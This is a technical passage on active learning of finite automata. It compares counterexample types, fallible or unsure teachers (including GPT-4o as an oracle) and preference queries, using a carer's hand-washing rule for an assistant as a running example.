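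The assistant could also start work with its current hypothesis and treat every complaint as a counterexample. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so the carer would have to complain at most three times about a four-state rule. This works only if the carer notices every mistake, and many would be invisible to them. If the hypothesis wrongly forbids something, the assistant never does it, and the carer may not realise it was an option. If the hypothesis wrongly allows something, the mistake is easier to see, but by the time the carer complains about `mwm`, somebody has already handled the patient's medicine with dirty hands.

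## How the choice of counterexample changes the count

When a person rejects a proposed rule, a bare "no" is not enough for efficient learning, as Wissmann confirms in a computer-checked proof. Algorithms such as L# can work with any counterexample, but some help far more than others. There are four kinds to compare:

- A shortest counterexample has the fewest possible events. Several words can tie for this, so some results require the smallest counterexample, which is the alphabetically first of the shortest ones.
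- A random counterexample comes from a fixed probability distribution over words, restricted to those on which the hypothesis and the target disagree.
- An arbitrary counterexample is any word on which they disagree. The worst-case bounds for L* and L# assume nothing more.
- An adversarially padded counterexample is genuine, but the teacher has added events that change nothing, to give the learner more work.

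### The cost of padding

When the carer rejects the lenient rule, the smallest counterexample is `mwm`. Suppose they put *p* `x` events in front of it. The original L* adds every prefix of the counterexample to its table, so each extra `x` brings three new rows. With three columns, that makes nine cells. Two of them repeat words from elsewhere in the table, which leaves seven new questions per `x`, and the whole run takes 43 + 7*p* membership queries. A learner that adds only one suffix, and finds it by binary search, needs very few extra questions:

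| `x` events before `mwm` | L* with all prefixes | Table with one suffix per counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 29 |
| 5 | 78 | 31 |
| 50 | 393 | 34 |
| 500 | 3,543 | 37 |

With 50 `x` events and half a minute per question, L* takes more than three hours of the carer's time, and the other method takes 17 minutes. The difference in how much the carer has to read is even larger. The words in L*'s questions contain about 10,800 events in total, because most of them include a long run of `x`, while the other method's words contain 141. Kruger's *How to handle long counterexamples* also proves a lower bound on the total number of events for L#.

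If the teacher always gives a shortest counterexample, the bounds no longer depend on *m*. Two DFAs that accept different languages disagree on some word whose length is at most their combined number of states minus two. A wrong hypothesis of L* has at most *n* − 1 states, so a shortest counterexample has at most 2*n* − 3 events, which is five for the washing task. The number of questions is then polynomial in *n* and *k* alone, even for the original L*.

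### Smallest counterexamples without membership queries

Angluin proved in 1990 that equivalence queries alone are not enough to learn DFAs in polynomial time if the teacher may choose any counterexample. Ibarra and Jiang had shown in *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* (1988) that they are enough if the teacher always gives a smallest counterexample. Their method took about *kn*³ counterexamples for a DFA with *n* states and *k* events, and *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata from Smallest Counterexamples* lowers this to fewer than *kn*². That limit is 48 for the washing task and 4,000 for a task with 20 states and ten events.

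These counterexamples are so useful because of the words the teacher passes over. There are 16 words before `mwm` in the order, and by returning `mwm` the carer also confirms that the lenient hypothesis is right about all 16. The learner can use this to find the faulty transition without asking anything:

1. It represents each state of the hypothesis by the smallest word that leads there. For the lenient rule these are the empty word, `w` and `wm`.
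2. It reads the counterexample until the part it has read is no longer one of these representatives. In `mwm` this happens at the first `m`, which the hypothesis sends back to "not washed".
3. It replaces that part with the state's representative, here the empty word, which leaves `wm`. This word comes earlier in the order, so the hypothesis must be right about it.
4. The hypothesis gives `wm` and `mwm` the same verdict and is wrong only about `mwm`. The transition for the first `m` must therefore lead to some other state.

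With `xxxxxmwm`, the same reasoning would wrongly locate the mistake in the transition for `x`, because the word with one fewer `x` is still a counterexample. If the smallest counterexample is itself a representative, the mistake is in whether that state is marked as accepting. An automaton has *kn* transitions with *n* possible destinations each, so ruling out one destination at a time is consistent with a bound of order *kn*².

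Ibarra and Jiang also show that requiring a shortest counterexample does not by itself make regular languages easier to learn. Angluin's family of morning and evening records helps explain why. Every candidate accepts only complete records, which all have the same length, so a teacher who must give a shortest counterexample can still pick the least useful record. The alphabetical rule removes this choice. Angluin's theorem depends on the teacher having it, so the two results are compatible.

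When all words have the same fixed length, *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata from Smallest Counterexamples* gives a method that needs about *kn* log *n* counterexamples. It also proves that every method needs at least about a quarter as many, so there is little room for improvement.

It is hard, though, for a person to find the smallest counterexample. To be sure that an eight-event word is the smallest, the carer would have to know that the hypothesis is right about all 3,280 shorter words. A program that compares two automata can do this instantly, but a person would in effect be answering thousands of uncounted membership queries.

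Smallest counterexamples also help with some rules that are not regular. *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (Penelle and Sreejith, 2025) studies finite automata with one added counter that can go up, go down or return to zero. Such a machine can check for equal numbers of washes and handlings. Earlier algorithms for learning these machines took exponential time in the worst case, but the paper's algorithm takes polynomial time if every counterexample is minimal.

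In formal synthesis, a learner proposes candidate programs and a verifier returns inputs on which they fail. Susmit Jha and Sanjit Seshia proved that minimal counterexamples do not allow such a method to succeed on any infinite family of programs where it would otherwise fail. The washing task suggests why, since a learner that receives `xxxxxmwm` can find `mwm` by asking about every earlier word, which takes many questions but only finitely many. Their theorem covers only whether the learner ever succeeds, not how many questions a minimal counterexample saves.

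### Random counterexamples

Angluin and Dohrn's *The Power of Random Counterexamples* (2017) considers a learner that may propose only rules from a finite class of *N* candidates. A worst-case teacher can force it to make a number of proposals proportional to *N*. If the teacher instead draws counterexamples at random from a distribution the learner knows, the expected number of proposals is at most log₂ *N*.

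The keypad shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each proposal must be a single code. A wrong proposal disagrees with the target on exactly two words, the proposed code and the real one. A hostile teacher can return the proposed code every time, ruling out only that code, so the learner may make 390,624 wrong proposals. If the teacher picks between the two words with equal probability, the learner finds out the real code after an average of two wrong proposals.

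*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for finite classes in general, with a slightly weaker bound. On any word, the remaining candidates split into those that accept it and those that reject it. The learner scores each candidate by the probability that it agrees with the majority on a random word, and proposes the one with the highest score. Words on which the proposal and the target agree add equally to both scores. Since the proposal's score is at least as high as the target's, the proposal must be in the majority at least as often as the target on the words where they differ, which are the possible counterexamples. They can't both be in the majority on such a word, so the target is in the majority at most half the time. When it isn't, the counterexample eliminates at least half the candidates.

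Each counterexample therefore halves the list with probability at least one half, and about 2 log₂ *N* counterexamples are enough on average. Chase, Freitag and Reyzin (2023) prove a bound of twice the Littlestone dimension in *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression*. The Littlestone dimension is never larger than log₂ *N* and can be much smaller.

For minimal DFAs with four states and three events, log₂ *N* is just under 25. For Angluin's family with *r* = 100, it is about 664, compared with more than three trillion equivalence queries in the worst case, and the learner still proposes only small DFAs. If all records are equally likely, half the time a random counterexample is a record that the person accepts and the hypothesis rejects. In such records, the choices the person doesn't care about are random, so each one rules out about half of the remaining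 wrong choices for every day at once.

The theorem requires the learner to know the distribution and the class to be finite. It limits only the number of queries, so the learner may still have to score an enormous number of candidates. Braverman and colleagues show why the class must be finite, using an example that also applies to a keypad code of unlimited length. If long words are rare in the distribution and the real code is very long, a random counterexample is almost always the learner's own wrong guess, so no limit on the expected number of queries holds for every code. For DFAs, the learner therefore needs an upper limit on *n*.

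Random and smallest counterexamples are both what Braverman and colleagues call symmetric. If the hypothesis and the target changed places, the teacher would return the same word, or draw from the same distribution. A learner that makes some random choices and knows a symmetric teacher's method needs an expected number of equivalence queries at most proportional to the Littlestone dimension. For DFAs, this dimension is at most of order *kn* log *n*. So the expected count can grow more slowly than *kn*² with smallest counterexamples too, if we ignore the learner's computing time.

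The random tests that replace equivalence queries produce counterexamples with exactly the right distribution, but if the rules differ on one day in a thousand, the person has to make about a thousand judgements to find one.

### What people are likely to supply

No study seems to have examined which counterexamples people choose when they reject a proposed automaton. In the closest work, the capture-the-flag experiment, some participants had to draw a losing route to reject a rule. Its results don't show whether people's counterexamples tend to be short, typical or full of irrelevant detail, so for now we can only guess from the theory.

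A carer who remembers an incident will probably describe a whole morning, with forty events of which three matter. This is an unintentionally padded counterexample, and binary search can handle it in at most six questions. When the carer describes a long morning that went well, the learner can also try leaving events out. Mousawi, San Pietro and Zilles (2026), in *Learning Shuffle Ideals with Membership Queries and Contrastive Examples*, do this for rules, such as the lenient rule, that accept any word containing certain events in a certain order, whatever happens in between. Their learner deletes one event at a time and keeps the deletion if the word is still acceptable, until only the necessary events are left. This takes at most on the order of *m*² questions.

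A typical case looks more like a random counterexample, but it may well lack the symmetry the theorem needs. For example, a carer who complains only when the assistant does something wrong always returns a word that the hypothesis accepts and the carer rejects. In the keypad example, this carer could say "not that code" 390,624 times, just as the hostile teacher does, without meaning to be unhelpful.

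People also flag a verdict as wrong without giving the right one. The learner can infer the right verdict if the only options are yes and no, but not if the person uses grades such as safe, risky, dangerous and fatal. Braverman and colleagues prove that with *g* grades, a learner that is told only that a grade is wrong may need a number of equivalence queries about *g* log *g* times the Littlestone dimension.

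### Corrections that locate the error

A carer who rejects `mwm` might add that it would have been fine with a wash at the start. This gives the learner a second word, `wmwm`, with the opposite verdict. Mousawi and colleagues study contrastive queries, in which the learner asks about one word and the teacher gives its verdict, along with a word that is as close to it as possible but has the opposite verdict. The learner can then conclude that every closer word has the same verdict as the one it asked about.

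Suppose closeness means similar length, and the learner asks whether the empty word is acceptable. The carer says no and adds that the closest acceptable word is `wm`. The learner can then infer that `w`, `m` and `x` are also unacceptable, because they are closer in length to the empty word than `wm` is. L* needs four membership queries and an equivalence query to learn the same five verdicts.

With the keypad, one contrastive query about a wrong code reveals the right one. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (2025) uses this kind of class to show that one accepted example can replace all *N* − 1 membership queries. It also proves that, under one measure of distance, a learner using contrastive queries asks at most two fewer questions than one that can make membership queries and request accepted and rejected examples, so most of the benefit in that case comes from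 seeing an accepted word at all.

With a better measure of distance, contrastive queries can be efficient where membership queries are not. For the rules about events in a certain order, Mousawi and colleagues prove that membership queries are efficient if exactly two alternative sequences would complete the task, but not if there are exactly three. Contrastive queries are efficient for any number of alternatives, as long as the alternatives all have the same length. The distance in this proof relies on the same ordering as smallest counterexamples, by length and then alphabetically, which a person is unlikely to follow. They may well suggest a similar word, but if it isn't the closest one, the learner will draw false conclusions about the words in between.

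The carer could instead point to the event that spoiled the task. If they reject `mwm` and mark the first `m`, meaning that nothing afterwards could have put it right, the learner knows that every word starting with `m` is unacceptable. This answers seven of the 13 questions in the third round of the one-suffix table method, reducing the total from 29 to 22. If 50 `x` events come before `mwm`, the mark also shows the learner where to look, so it can check that place with one question about `mwm` instead of the five that binary search takes.

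Some counterexamples have no such event. The carer rejects `w` because nobody handled the medicine, and an omission has no position in the word. A word that the carer accepts and the hypothesis rejects also has no event to mark.

A reason gives the learner more information than a mark because it covers many words at once. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, where a program taught regular expressions to a language model. The program returned either individual counterexamples or patterns that each stood for many words with the same fault, such as words with any digit in one position. When the target expression had repetitions nested two deep, the model found 18 of 21 targets with patterns and 10 with individual words. With three levels of nesting, it found 16 with patterns and 11 with individual words.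 These are single runs, but patterns did at least as well as individual words at every other level of difficulty.

The program computed its patterns from the target, so they were always correct, but a person's reason may be too broad or too vague. "You touched the medicine before washing" explains why `mwm` is unacceptable, but the learner needs one more membership query, about `mwwm`, to find out whether washing twice afterwards would have been enough.

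## Teachers who make mistakes or do not know

The table method with one suffix per counterexample learns the washing task with 29 membership queries. If a person gives a wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, independently for each question, they answer all 29 correctly with probability 0.95²⁹, or about 23 per cent. The probability is 11 per cent for the original L*, which asks 43 questions, and 34 per cent for a discrimination tree, which asks 21. Asking fewer questions helps, but even with 21 questions the learner will usually receive at least one wrong answer.

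Suppose the carer rejects `wwm` by mistake in the second round of L*. The row for `ww` should be "no, yes", like the row for `w`. With the mistake it becomes "no, no", which is the row of the empty word, so L* treats a second wash as a return to "not washed". Its hypothesis allows the assistant to handle the medicine after one wash or three, but not after two. The table is closed and consistent, so those checks do not reveal the mistake.

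When the carer returns the counterexample `mwm`, L* adds the column `wm`. The wrong verdict on `wwm` then also appears in the row for `w`, because `w` followed by `wm` is `wwm`. The rows for `w` and `wx` no longer match, so L* adds a fifth state. In its new hypothesis, a second wash undoes the first only if the two are consecutive.

What the learner can do about this depends on how the wrong answers arise:

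| Kind of answer | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random error | The carer sometimes presses the wrong button | Asking the same question again |
| Persistent random error | The carer misjudges a few scattered words, and does so every time | Asking related questions |
| Limited number of malicious errors | The wrong answers fall on whichever words do the most harm | Correct counterexamples |
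| Structured error | The carer overlooks any handling that comes before the first wash | Someone who notices the pattern |
| "Don't know" | The carer is unsure whether a later wash makes up for an early mistake | Accepting any rule that fits the definite answers |

The same distinctions apply when a person compares two words instead of judging one.

### Asking the same question again

Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe an earlier model by Sakakibara in which every answer has its own independent chance η of being wrong, even when the question is a repeat. If η is below one half, the learner can ask each question *r* times, with *r* odd, and go with the majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−2*r*(½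 − η)²). For all *q* verdicts to be right with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that each is wrong with probability at most δ/*q*. This gives

*r* ≥ ln(*q*/δ) / (2(½ − η)²).

The number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of *q*, but it rises steeply as η approaches one half. For 29 questions and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 17 repetitions if η is 5 per cent and 319 if it is 40 per cent. At low error rates, this is more than necessary. An exact calculation for η = 5 per cent shows that five repetitions give a 97 per cent probability that all 29 verdicts are right. If the learner stops repeating a question once three answers agree, the carer gives about 92 answers on average, which takes 46 minutes instead of 15.

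Majority voting does not correct persistent error. If a carer always misjudges `wwm`, asking five times produces five wrong answers. Voting also fails when a language model's answers vary but are wrong more often than right. If a model is right about a certain word 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 answers is right only about 2 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues call this a persistent error too. They asked GPT-4o-mini 30 times whether each of a set of binary numbers was divisible by three, and for several numbers most of the answers were wrong.

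People probably fall somewhere in between, since someone who hears the same question twice may simply repeat their first answer. Their mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly across questions. Angluin and colleagues describe how Lang and Baum tried to use membership queries to recognise handwritten digits. The attempt failed because the program asked about blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people gave very inconsistent answers. A learner of automata may have the same problem, because a question about a word like `mwm` is useful precisely when two plausible rules disagree on the answer.

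### Asking related questions

If the carer always gets `wwm` wrong, the learner can still find out that a second wash does no harm by asking about `wwxm`, `wwwm` and other words that begin with two washes. Ron and Rubinfeld (1995), in *Learning Fallible Deterministic Finite Automata*, prove that a learner can correct most persistent errors by using the automaton's structure in this way. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, uses only membership queries, and works for any fixed error rate below one half, as long as the errors are independent from word to word. The result is approximate. It can be made as accurate as desired, but accuracy is measured under the uniform distribution, in which all the words under consideration are equally likely.

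A short calculation shows why related questions help. Take two histories and add the same continuation to both. If the true verdicts agree, the recorded verdicts differ only when exactly one of the two answers is wrong, which has probability 2η(1 − η). If the true verdicts differ, the recorded ones differ unless exactly one answer is wrong. So if the histories truly differ on a share *d* of continuations, the expected share of recorded disagreements is

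2η(1 − η) + *d*(1 − 2η)².

The first term is the noise floor, which is how often errors make the verdicts disagree even when two histories lead to the same state. At a 5 per cent error rate, it is 9.5 per cent. The states "not washed" and "violated" differ on 48 per cent of random ten-event continuations, so their recorded verdicts disagree about 49 per cent of the time, which is easy to distinguish from the noise floor.

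Let γ be the second term, the gap above the floor. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2 ln(2/α)/γ² continuations are enough to tell the two cases apart with at most an α chance of being wrong. For α = 0.05 and a teacher's error rate of 5 per cent, this pair of states takes 49 continuations. At an error rate of 40 per cent, the floor rises to 48 per cent and the gap shrinks to two percentage points, so the learner needs about 20,000. Learning is still possible at that rate, but no person would answer that many questions.

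The keypad example shows why the guarantee can only be approximate. A person with 5 per cent persistent error would wrongly accept about 19,500 of the 390,625 possible codes, and the learner could not tell the real code from these using the person's answers. As with random tests, a learner can meet the guarantee by concluding that no code is acceptable.

### Restarting after a contradiction

Angluin and colleagues assume that an adversary chooses which membership queries get wrong answers. These answers are persistent, so repeating a query gets the same answer. Equivalence queries still get correct answers. The number of wrongly answered words plus their total length can be at most *L*. A single error on `wwm` counts as four towards this limit, one for the word and three for its length.

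This measure suits automata well because exceptions of total size *L* add at most *L* states to the minimal DFA. For example, a carer who follows the washing rule but always rejects `wwm` is a truthful teacher of a slightly different regular language, one with a single exception. The minimal DFA for that language has eight states instead of four, because each prefix of `wwm`, including the empty word and `wwm` itself, needs its own state.

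LearnAnyway, the method in the paper, uses this fact to make an ordinary learner such as L* tolerate errors:

1. It runs the learner as usual and stores every counterexample with its correct verdict.
2. Before asking a membership query, it checks whether a stored counterexample already answers it.
3. If a new counterexample contradicts an earlier membership answer, it discards everything except the counterexamples and starts again.

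Between restarts, every answer the learner receives is correct for the target with exceptions. The learner therefore either meets a contradiction or learns that larger automaton, in which case any remaining counterexample is one of the exceptions. Every restart permanently corrects at least one wrong answer, so there is at most one restart per wrongly answered word. Angluin and colleagues conclude that DFAs remain learnable in polynomial time, with the polynomial also depending on *L*.

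In the washing example, L* asks 50 membership queries before it proposes the five-state hypothesis. If the carer then returns the shortest counterexample, `wwm`, the learner finds the contradiction immediately. LearnAnyway as published would then repeat most of its questions. A learner could instead keep the other answers, since persistent answers won't change, and check new hypotheses against the stored counterexamples. It would finish with 50 membership queries and four equivalence queries, compared with 43 and three if the carer made no mistakes.

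The carer could also return `xwwm`, which contradicts none of the answers the learner has received. L* would then continue, building the mistake into its rule, and might propose up to eight hypotheses before it received `wwm` as a counterexample.

The method suits a teacher who makes only a few mistakes in total, but a person who errs 5 per cent of the time makes more mistakes the longer the questioning goes on. Long words make this worse, because one wrong answer about a word of 40 events can add 41 states. Chen and colleagues consider LearnAnyway impractical with language models for a similar reason, since longer counterexamples lead to more questions and therefore more errors.

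### Random and structured errors

LearnAnyway needs correct counterexamples. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* studies a learner whose counterexamples may be wrong, because it tests its hypotheses on random words and the same fallible teacher judges those words too. The experiments ran a discrimination-tree learner for at most 250 rounds on random automata with about 20 to 60 states.

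The paper measures success by the information gain, which is the share of words that the teacher gets wrong divided by the share that the learned automaton gets wrong. A gain above 1 means that the learner has removed some of the noise. These are the averages when the teacher's errors were random and persistent:

| Words the teacher gets wrong | Words the learned automaton gets wrong | Information gain |
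|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.07 |
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.11 |
| 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.75 |
| 0.15% | 0.027% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 15.8 |

The algorithm copes well with random noise, as the paper concludes, but only at very low error rates. When the teacher gave one wrong answer in a hundred, the learned automaton was wrong over twelve times as often as the teacher. The error rate the algorithm can tolerate depends somewhat on word length, which averaged 99 events here. With words averaging 19 events, the learner still removed some noise at an error rate of 0.25 per cent.

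The random tests probably explain much of this. With the paper's settings, even the first test uses about 1,200 words. A teacher who errs on one word in a thousand has a 70 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in that test, and one mistake is enough to make the learner reject a correct hypothesis. The learner then adds states to account for the mistake. At 1 per cent error, the learned automata had 183 states on average. A carer with a 5 per cent error rate would likewise contradict the correct washing rule about 25 times in its 508-word test.

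The paper tried three other kinds of noise:

- **Misread events.** The teacher judges a word in which some events have randomly changed into others. The results resemble those in the table, with a gain of about 40 when the teacher got fewer than 0.1 per cent of words wrong and 0.2 when it got more than 0.5 per cent wrong.
- **A counter.** Every event has a number, and the teacher wrongly accepts any word whose numbers add up to zero or less. The gain stayed between 0.48 and 0.72 at every noise level, even when the teacher was wrong about only one word in 4,000.
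- **A forbidden opening.** The rule rejects every word that starts in a certain way, but the teacher accepts half of these words at random. The learned automaton was somewhat closer to the real rule than to one that accepts all of them.

The counter does so much harm because its errors follow a rule, and the learner tries to learn that rule along with the real one. Random errors give the learner no such rule to learn, and the paper proves that flipping verdicts at random almost surely produces a language that no computer program could list.

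A person's errors can be even more regular. A carer who overlooks any handling before the first wash, for example, accepts `mwm` because they notice only the `wm` at the end. All their answers fit the lenient three-state rule exactly, so the learner cannot distinguish them from a perfect teacher of that wrong language. Because the answers never contradict one another, neither repeated nor related questions can expose the mistake. It can be discovered only if the carer or somebody else recognises a counterexample that the carer has so far misjudged.

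### CAPAL and language models as teachers

Chen and colleagues designed CAPAL for a teacher that is a language model. The model reads a description of the rule in ordinary language and then judges words. CAPAL assumes that membership answers may be persistently wrong, at an average rate η below one half, but that equivalence answers are always correct.

The algorithm follows L* but replaces the comparison of rows with a statistical test of whether two histories lead to the same state:

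1. It estimates η from a few dozen questions and calculates the noise floor 2η(1 − η).
2. It compares the stored verdicts for two histories on *s* continuations. If the share of disagreements is at most the noise floor plus a tolerance of √(ln(2/α)/(2*s*)), it treats the histories as leading to the same state. The tolerance also has a fixed upper limit.
3. It builds a hypothesis from the resulting groups of histories. If the same event leads from one group into two different ones, a discrimination tree supplies a continuation for repairing this.
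4. It trusts the verdict of a counterexample over any stored answer. If the counterexample reveals a wrong transition, CAPAL adds the suffix that shows it. If only the verdict of a state is wrong, CAPAL corrects it without adding a column, since more questions would bring more errors.

In the paper's example, the target is the set of words with an even number of *a*'s, and the teacher wrongly accepts the word *a*. CAPAL still finds both states, because other continuations distinguish them, but it marks both as accepting. The counterexample *a* then corrects the mistake.

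With high probability, CAPAL needs a number of equivalence queries of order *n* and a number of membership queries of order

*kn*²ρ + *nm* + *sknρ*,

where every state is reachable by a history of at most ρ events. The last term is the price of the statistical test. Chen and colleagues treat *s* as a constant, which leaves a bound much like that of L*. For the washing task, ρ is 2. With 49 continuations the last term is 1,176, while the first is only 96, so for a small rule the test dominates the count.

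The number *s* is constant only if every pair of states differs on a good share of the continuations that the learner samples. The washing task has no single length of continuation that suits all its pairs:

| Pair of states | Share of the 13 continuations with up to two events that separate them | Share of random ten-event continuations that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| not washed / washed | 38% | 50% |
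| not washed / done | 92% | 52% |
| not washed / violated | 8% | 48% |
| washed / done | 54% | 2% |
| washed / violated | 46% | 98% |
| done / violated | 100% | 100% |

A continuation of ten random events almost always includes handling the medicine, after which "washed" and "done" get the same verdict. At 5 per cent error, the test would need about 37,000 such continuations to separate these two states. With short continuations, "not washed" and "violated" look alike instead. L* would separate that pair as soon as it had the column `wm`, but in CAPAL's test `wm` is just one vote among *s*. The problem is worse for the keypad, whose starting state and trap differ on one continuation of eight presses. The formula then requires more than a trillion continuations, but only 390,625 of that length exist.

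The experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and several ways of getting answers from it. The table shows how often its answers were wrong and how often each learner found exactly the right automaton:

| How the model answered | Wrong answers | L* | TTT | LearnAnyway | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, with true or false | 15.6% | 7% | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| After reasoning step by step | 6.8% | 39% | 43% | 50% | 57% |
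| After reasoning and a second check | 4.4% | 43% | 46% | 71% | 68% |
| After reasoning, with similar words and their verdicts as examples | 4.7% | 54% | 57% | 71% | 82% |
| By writing a program that judges every word | 1.3% | 68% | 75% | 79% | 93% |

CAPAL did best with four of the five methods. It asked the model an average of 44 questions per automaton when the model answered directly, and 29 to 31 when the model reasoned first. Chen and colleagues say they used 200 automata with 2 to 50 states. However, every success rate in their table is a multiple of 1/28, and most of these rates are impossible with 200 automata, so the table probably covers 28. In the fourth row, CAPAL would then have succeeded on 23 automata and LearnAnyway on 20.

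The better methods of answering made more difference than the choice of learner. L* with the program succeeded more often than CAPAL with plain step-by-step reasoning. A newer model would presumably make fewer mistakes. But a mistake in its program would affect every word of a certain kind, whereas the same-state test assumes that errors are scattered.

CAPAL's guarantee of a correct result depends entirely on the equivalence queries. In the paper's self-driving car example, a simulator supplies the counterexamples, but like the simulated home, it doesn't contain the designer's intent.

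Chen and colleagues tested a teacher who misses the error in a wrong hypothesis up to 10 per cent of the time. CAPAL still found the right automaton in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of runs. Asking up to four times about each hypothesis brought this close to 100 per cent, because four independent misses in a row happen only once in 10,000 cases. Applying this to a person again assumes that each error is independent, but someone who has just overlooked `mwm` may well overlook it on the next three readings. People in the capture-the-flag experiments also approved a wrong rule far more often than 10 per cent of the time.

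### Teachers who say "don't know"

A "don't know" is easier to handle than a wrong answer, because the learner knows which answer is missing. Some kinds of rule still become exponentially harder to learn when the person can't answer every question. Angluin and colleagues prove this with an example that amounts to finding the one right jar among 64, with eight jars on each of eight shelves. Three yes-or-no questions identify the shelf and seven more identify the jar. If the person can't answer the three questions about the shelf, the learner may need 63 questions instead of ten.

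Regular languages avoid this increase because the learner can guess an answer for every "don't know" and let LearnAnyway correct the wrong guesses. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* (Angluin and Slonim, 1994) studies a teacher whose "don't know" answers are random and persistent, which lets the learner tolerate many more of them. It left open whether DFAs can be learned from such a teacher. *Learning Regular Sets with an Incomplete Membership Oracle* (Bshouty and Owshanko, 2001) gives an efficient algorithm for doing so that also uses equivalence queries.

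A person's doubts are often systematic. Suppose the carer can't decide between the strict rule and the lenient one. They say yes to words that both rules accept, no to words that both reject, and "don't know" to words on which the rules disagree, such as `mwm`. A learner can treat "don't know" as a third verdict and learn exactly when the carer is unsure. This takes six states, more than either rule needs.

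The other option is to accept any automaton that agrees with the definite answers. Laumen and colleagues call this a separating automaton, and their variant of L# finds the smallest one. The variant never counts a "don't know" as a difference between two histories. A constraint solver looks for the smallest automaton that fits all the definite answers, and the teacher either approves it or returns a word with a definite verdict that the automaton misclassifies.

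In the worst case, the number of queries of both kinds grows exponentially with the size of the smallest separating automaton, but the method often works in practice. Laumen and colleagues tested their algorithm on 1,900 problems in which the teacher knew the verdicts on only 20 random words, each 30 events long, and their prefixes. It solved 1,805 of these problems within 200 seconds each, compared with 1,073 for an older method based on L*.

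The approach is useful when the missing verdicts don't matter. Laumen and colleagues describe an online shop that crashes when a customer removes an item after adding it twice. An exact description of the inputs that cause the crash takes 20 states, many of which track logins and logouts. If the teacher may leave irrelevant inputs undecided, a short description of the bug is enough.

Unfortunately, the same approach leads the learner to accept `mwm` for the undecided carer, because it treats "don't know" as "don't care". The lenient rule is the only three-state automaton that fits the carer's definite answers, and the strict rule needs four states, so the learner chooses the lenient rule. A cautious designer could count every "don't know" as a no, which gives the strict rule here. But Stan and colleagues point out that with such fixed conventions, the resulting language may not be regular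 even when some regular language would fit.

Their own algorithm accepts any language in a class of acceptable targets, not necessarily the one with the smallest automaton. On a set of separation problems, it solved 98 per cent of the instances, compared with 96 per cent for the older L*-based method, and took six seconds on average instead of 24. But missing verdicts make counterexamples harder to use, because binary search can land on a word for which the teacher answers "don't know". The learner may then have to check every position in the counterexample.

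Stan and colleagues also allow the teacher to answer with an implication, meaning that if one word is acceptable, so is another. They designed this for verifying computer systems, where a program can work out the implications, but it may suit people too. The undecided carer can't say whether `mwm` or `mwwm` is acceptable, but can still answer that two washes after the mistake are enough if one is.

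## Comparisons in place of yes-or-no answers

A carer who can't decide whether `mwm` is acceptable may still be sure that it is worse than `wm` and better than `m`. In a preference query, the learner presents two words, and the teacher says which one they prefer or that the two are equally good. Some methods also let the teacher answer that the two can't be compared, for instance because one course of action is careless and the other is late.

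To learn a rule from such answers, the learner must know how preference relates to acceptance. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, assume that the teacher never prefers a rejected word to an accepted one, and that two words the teacher considers equally good are either both accepted or both rejected. They call such preferences membership-respecting. The teacher may still prefer one accepted word to another, perhaps because it is quicker, or one rejected word to another.

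### What a comparison reveals

Suppose the learner knows that the task requires washing and handling the medicine, but not in which order. The two candidates are the strict rule and a rule that requires a wash after the last handling. The strict rule accepts `wm` and rejects `mw`, and the second rule does the opposite. If the carer prefers `wm`, the second rule must be wrong, because the carer would not prefer a rejected word to an accepted one. If they prefer `mw`, the strict rule is wrong. Shah and colleagues show that comparing two words always separates two rules when each rule accepts only the word that the other rejects, as long as the teacher can compare the words.

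No such pair of words exists for the strict and lenient rules, because the lenient rule accepts everything that the strict rule accepts. Whether a comparison separates these two depends on the answer:

| Words compared | Answers that rule out the strict rule | Answers that rule out the lenient rule | Answers that rule out neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| `wm` and `mwm` | `mwm` is better; equally good | none | `wm` is better; can't compare |
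| `mwm` and `m` | none | `m` is better; equally good | `mwm` is better; can't compare |
| `wm` and `m` | none from a truthful teacher | none from a truthful teacher | `wm` is better; can't compare |

The third comparison is useless because the two rules agree on both words. The first two could help, but the carer described above would prefer `wm` to `mwm` and `mwm` to `m`, and these answers fit both rules.

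### Why comparisons alone don't fix the line

An earlier example had a carer who rates `wm` as good, `mwm` as tolerable and `m` as bad. Even if the learner finds out the grade order of every possible word, four rules still fit:

- accept nothing
- accept only the good words, which is the strict rule
- accept the good and the tolerable words, which is the lenient rule
- accept everything.

Shah and colleagues point out that "accept everything" and "accept nothing" are compatible with every preference order, so no number of comparisons can rule out either.

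Once the learner knows the order, it can find the line with few membership queries. Here it asks about `mwm` first, then about `m` if the answer is yes or `wm` if the answer is no. These two questions are enough to choose among the four rules. With *g* grades, the line can go in *g* + 1 places, and binary search finds the right one with ⌈log₂(*g* + 1)⌉ membership queries, which is ten for 1,000 grades.

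But learning the order first can be the harder part. The three-grade machine has six states, compared with four for the strict rule and three for the lenient rule. A preference for speed could even create an unlimited number of grades, which no finite automaton can represent.

### REMAP

Hsiung and colleagues avoid the problem of where to draw the line between yes and no by making stronger assumptions. Their algorithm, REMAP, is a version of L* that asks preference queries instead of membership queries. It learns an automaton whose states each have one of *g* ordered outputs. A DFA is the case with two outputs, no and yes. The teacher must be able to compare any two words, and must call them equally good exactly when they have the same output.

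REMAP works as follows:

1. It sets up the same table as L*, but each cell contains a variable that stands for the unknown output of its word.
2. It sorts the words by asking preference queries, and records each answer as an equation or an inequality between two variables.
3. It merges variables that must be equal, which leaves at most *g* different ones. Two rows can now match even though the learner doesn't know any of the outputs in them.
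4. It makes the table closed and consistent, as in L*. This determines the states and transitions of the hypothesis, but not yet the outputs.
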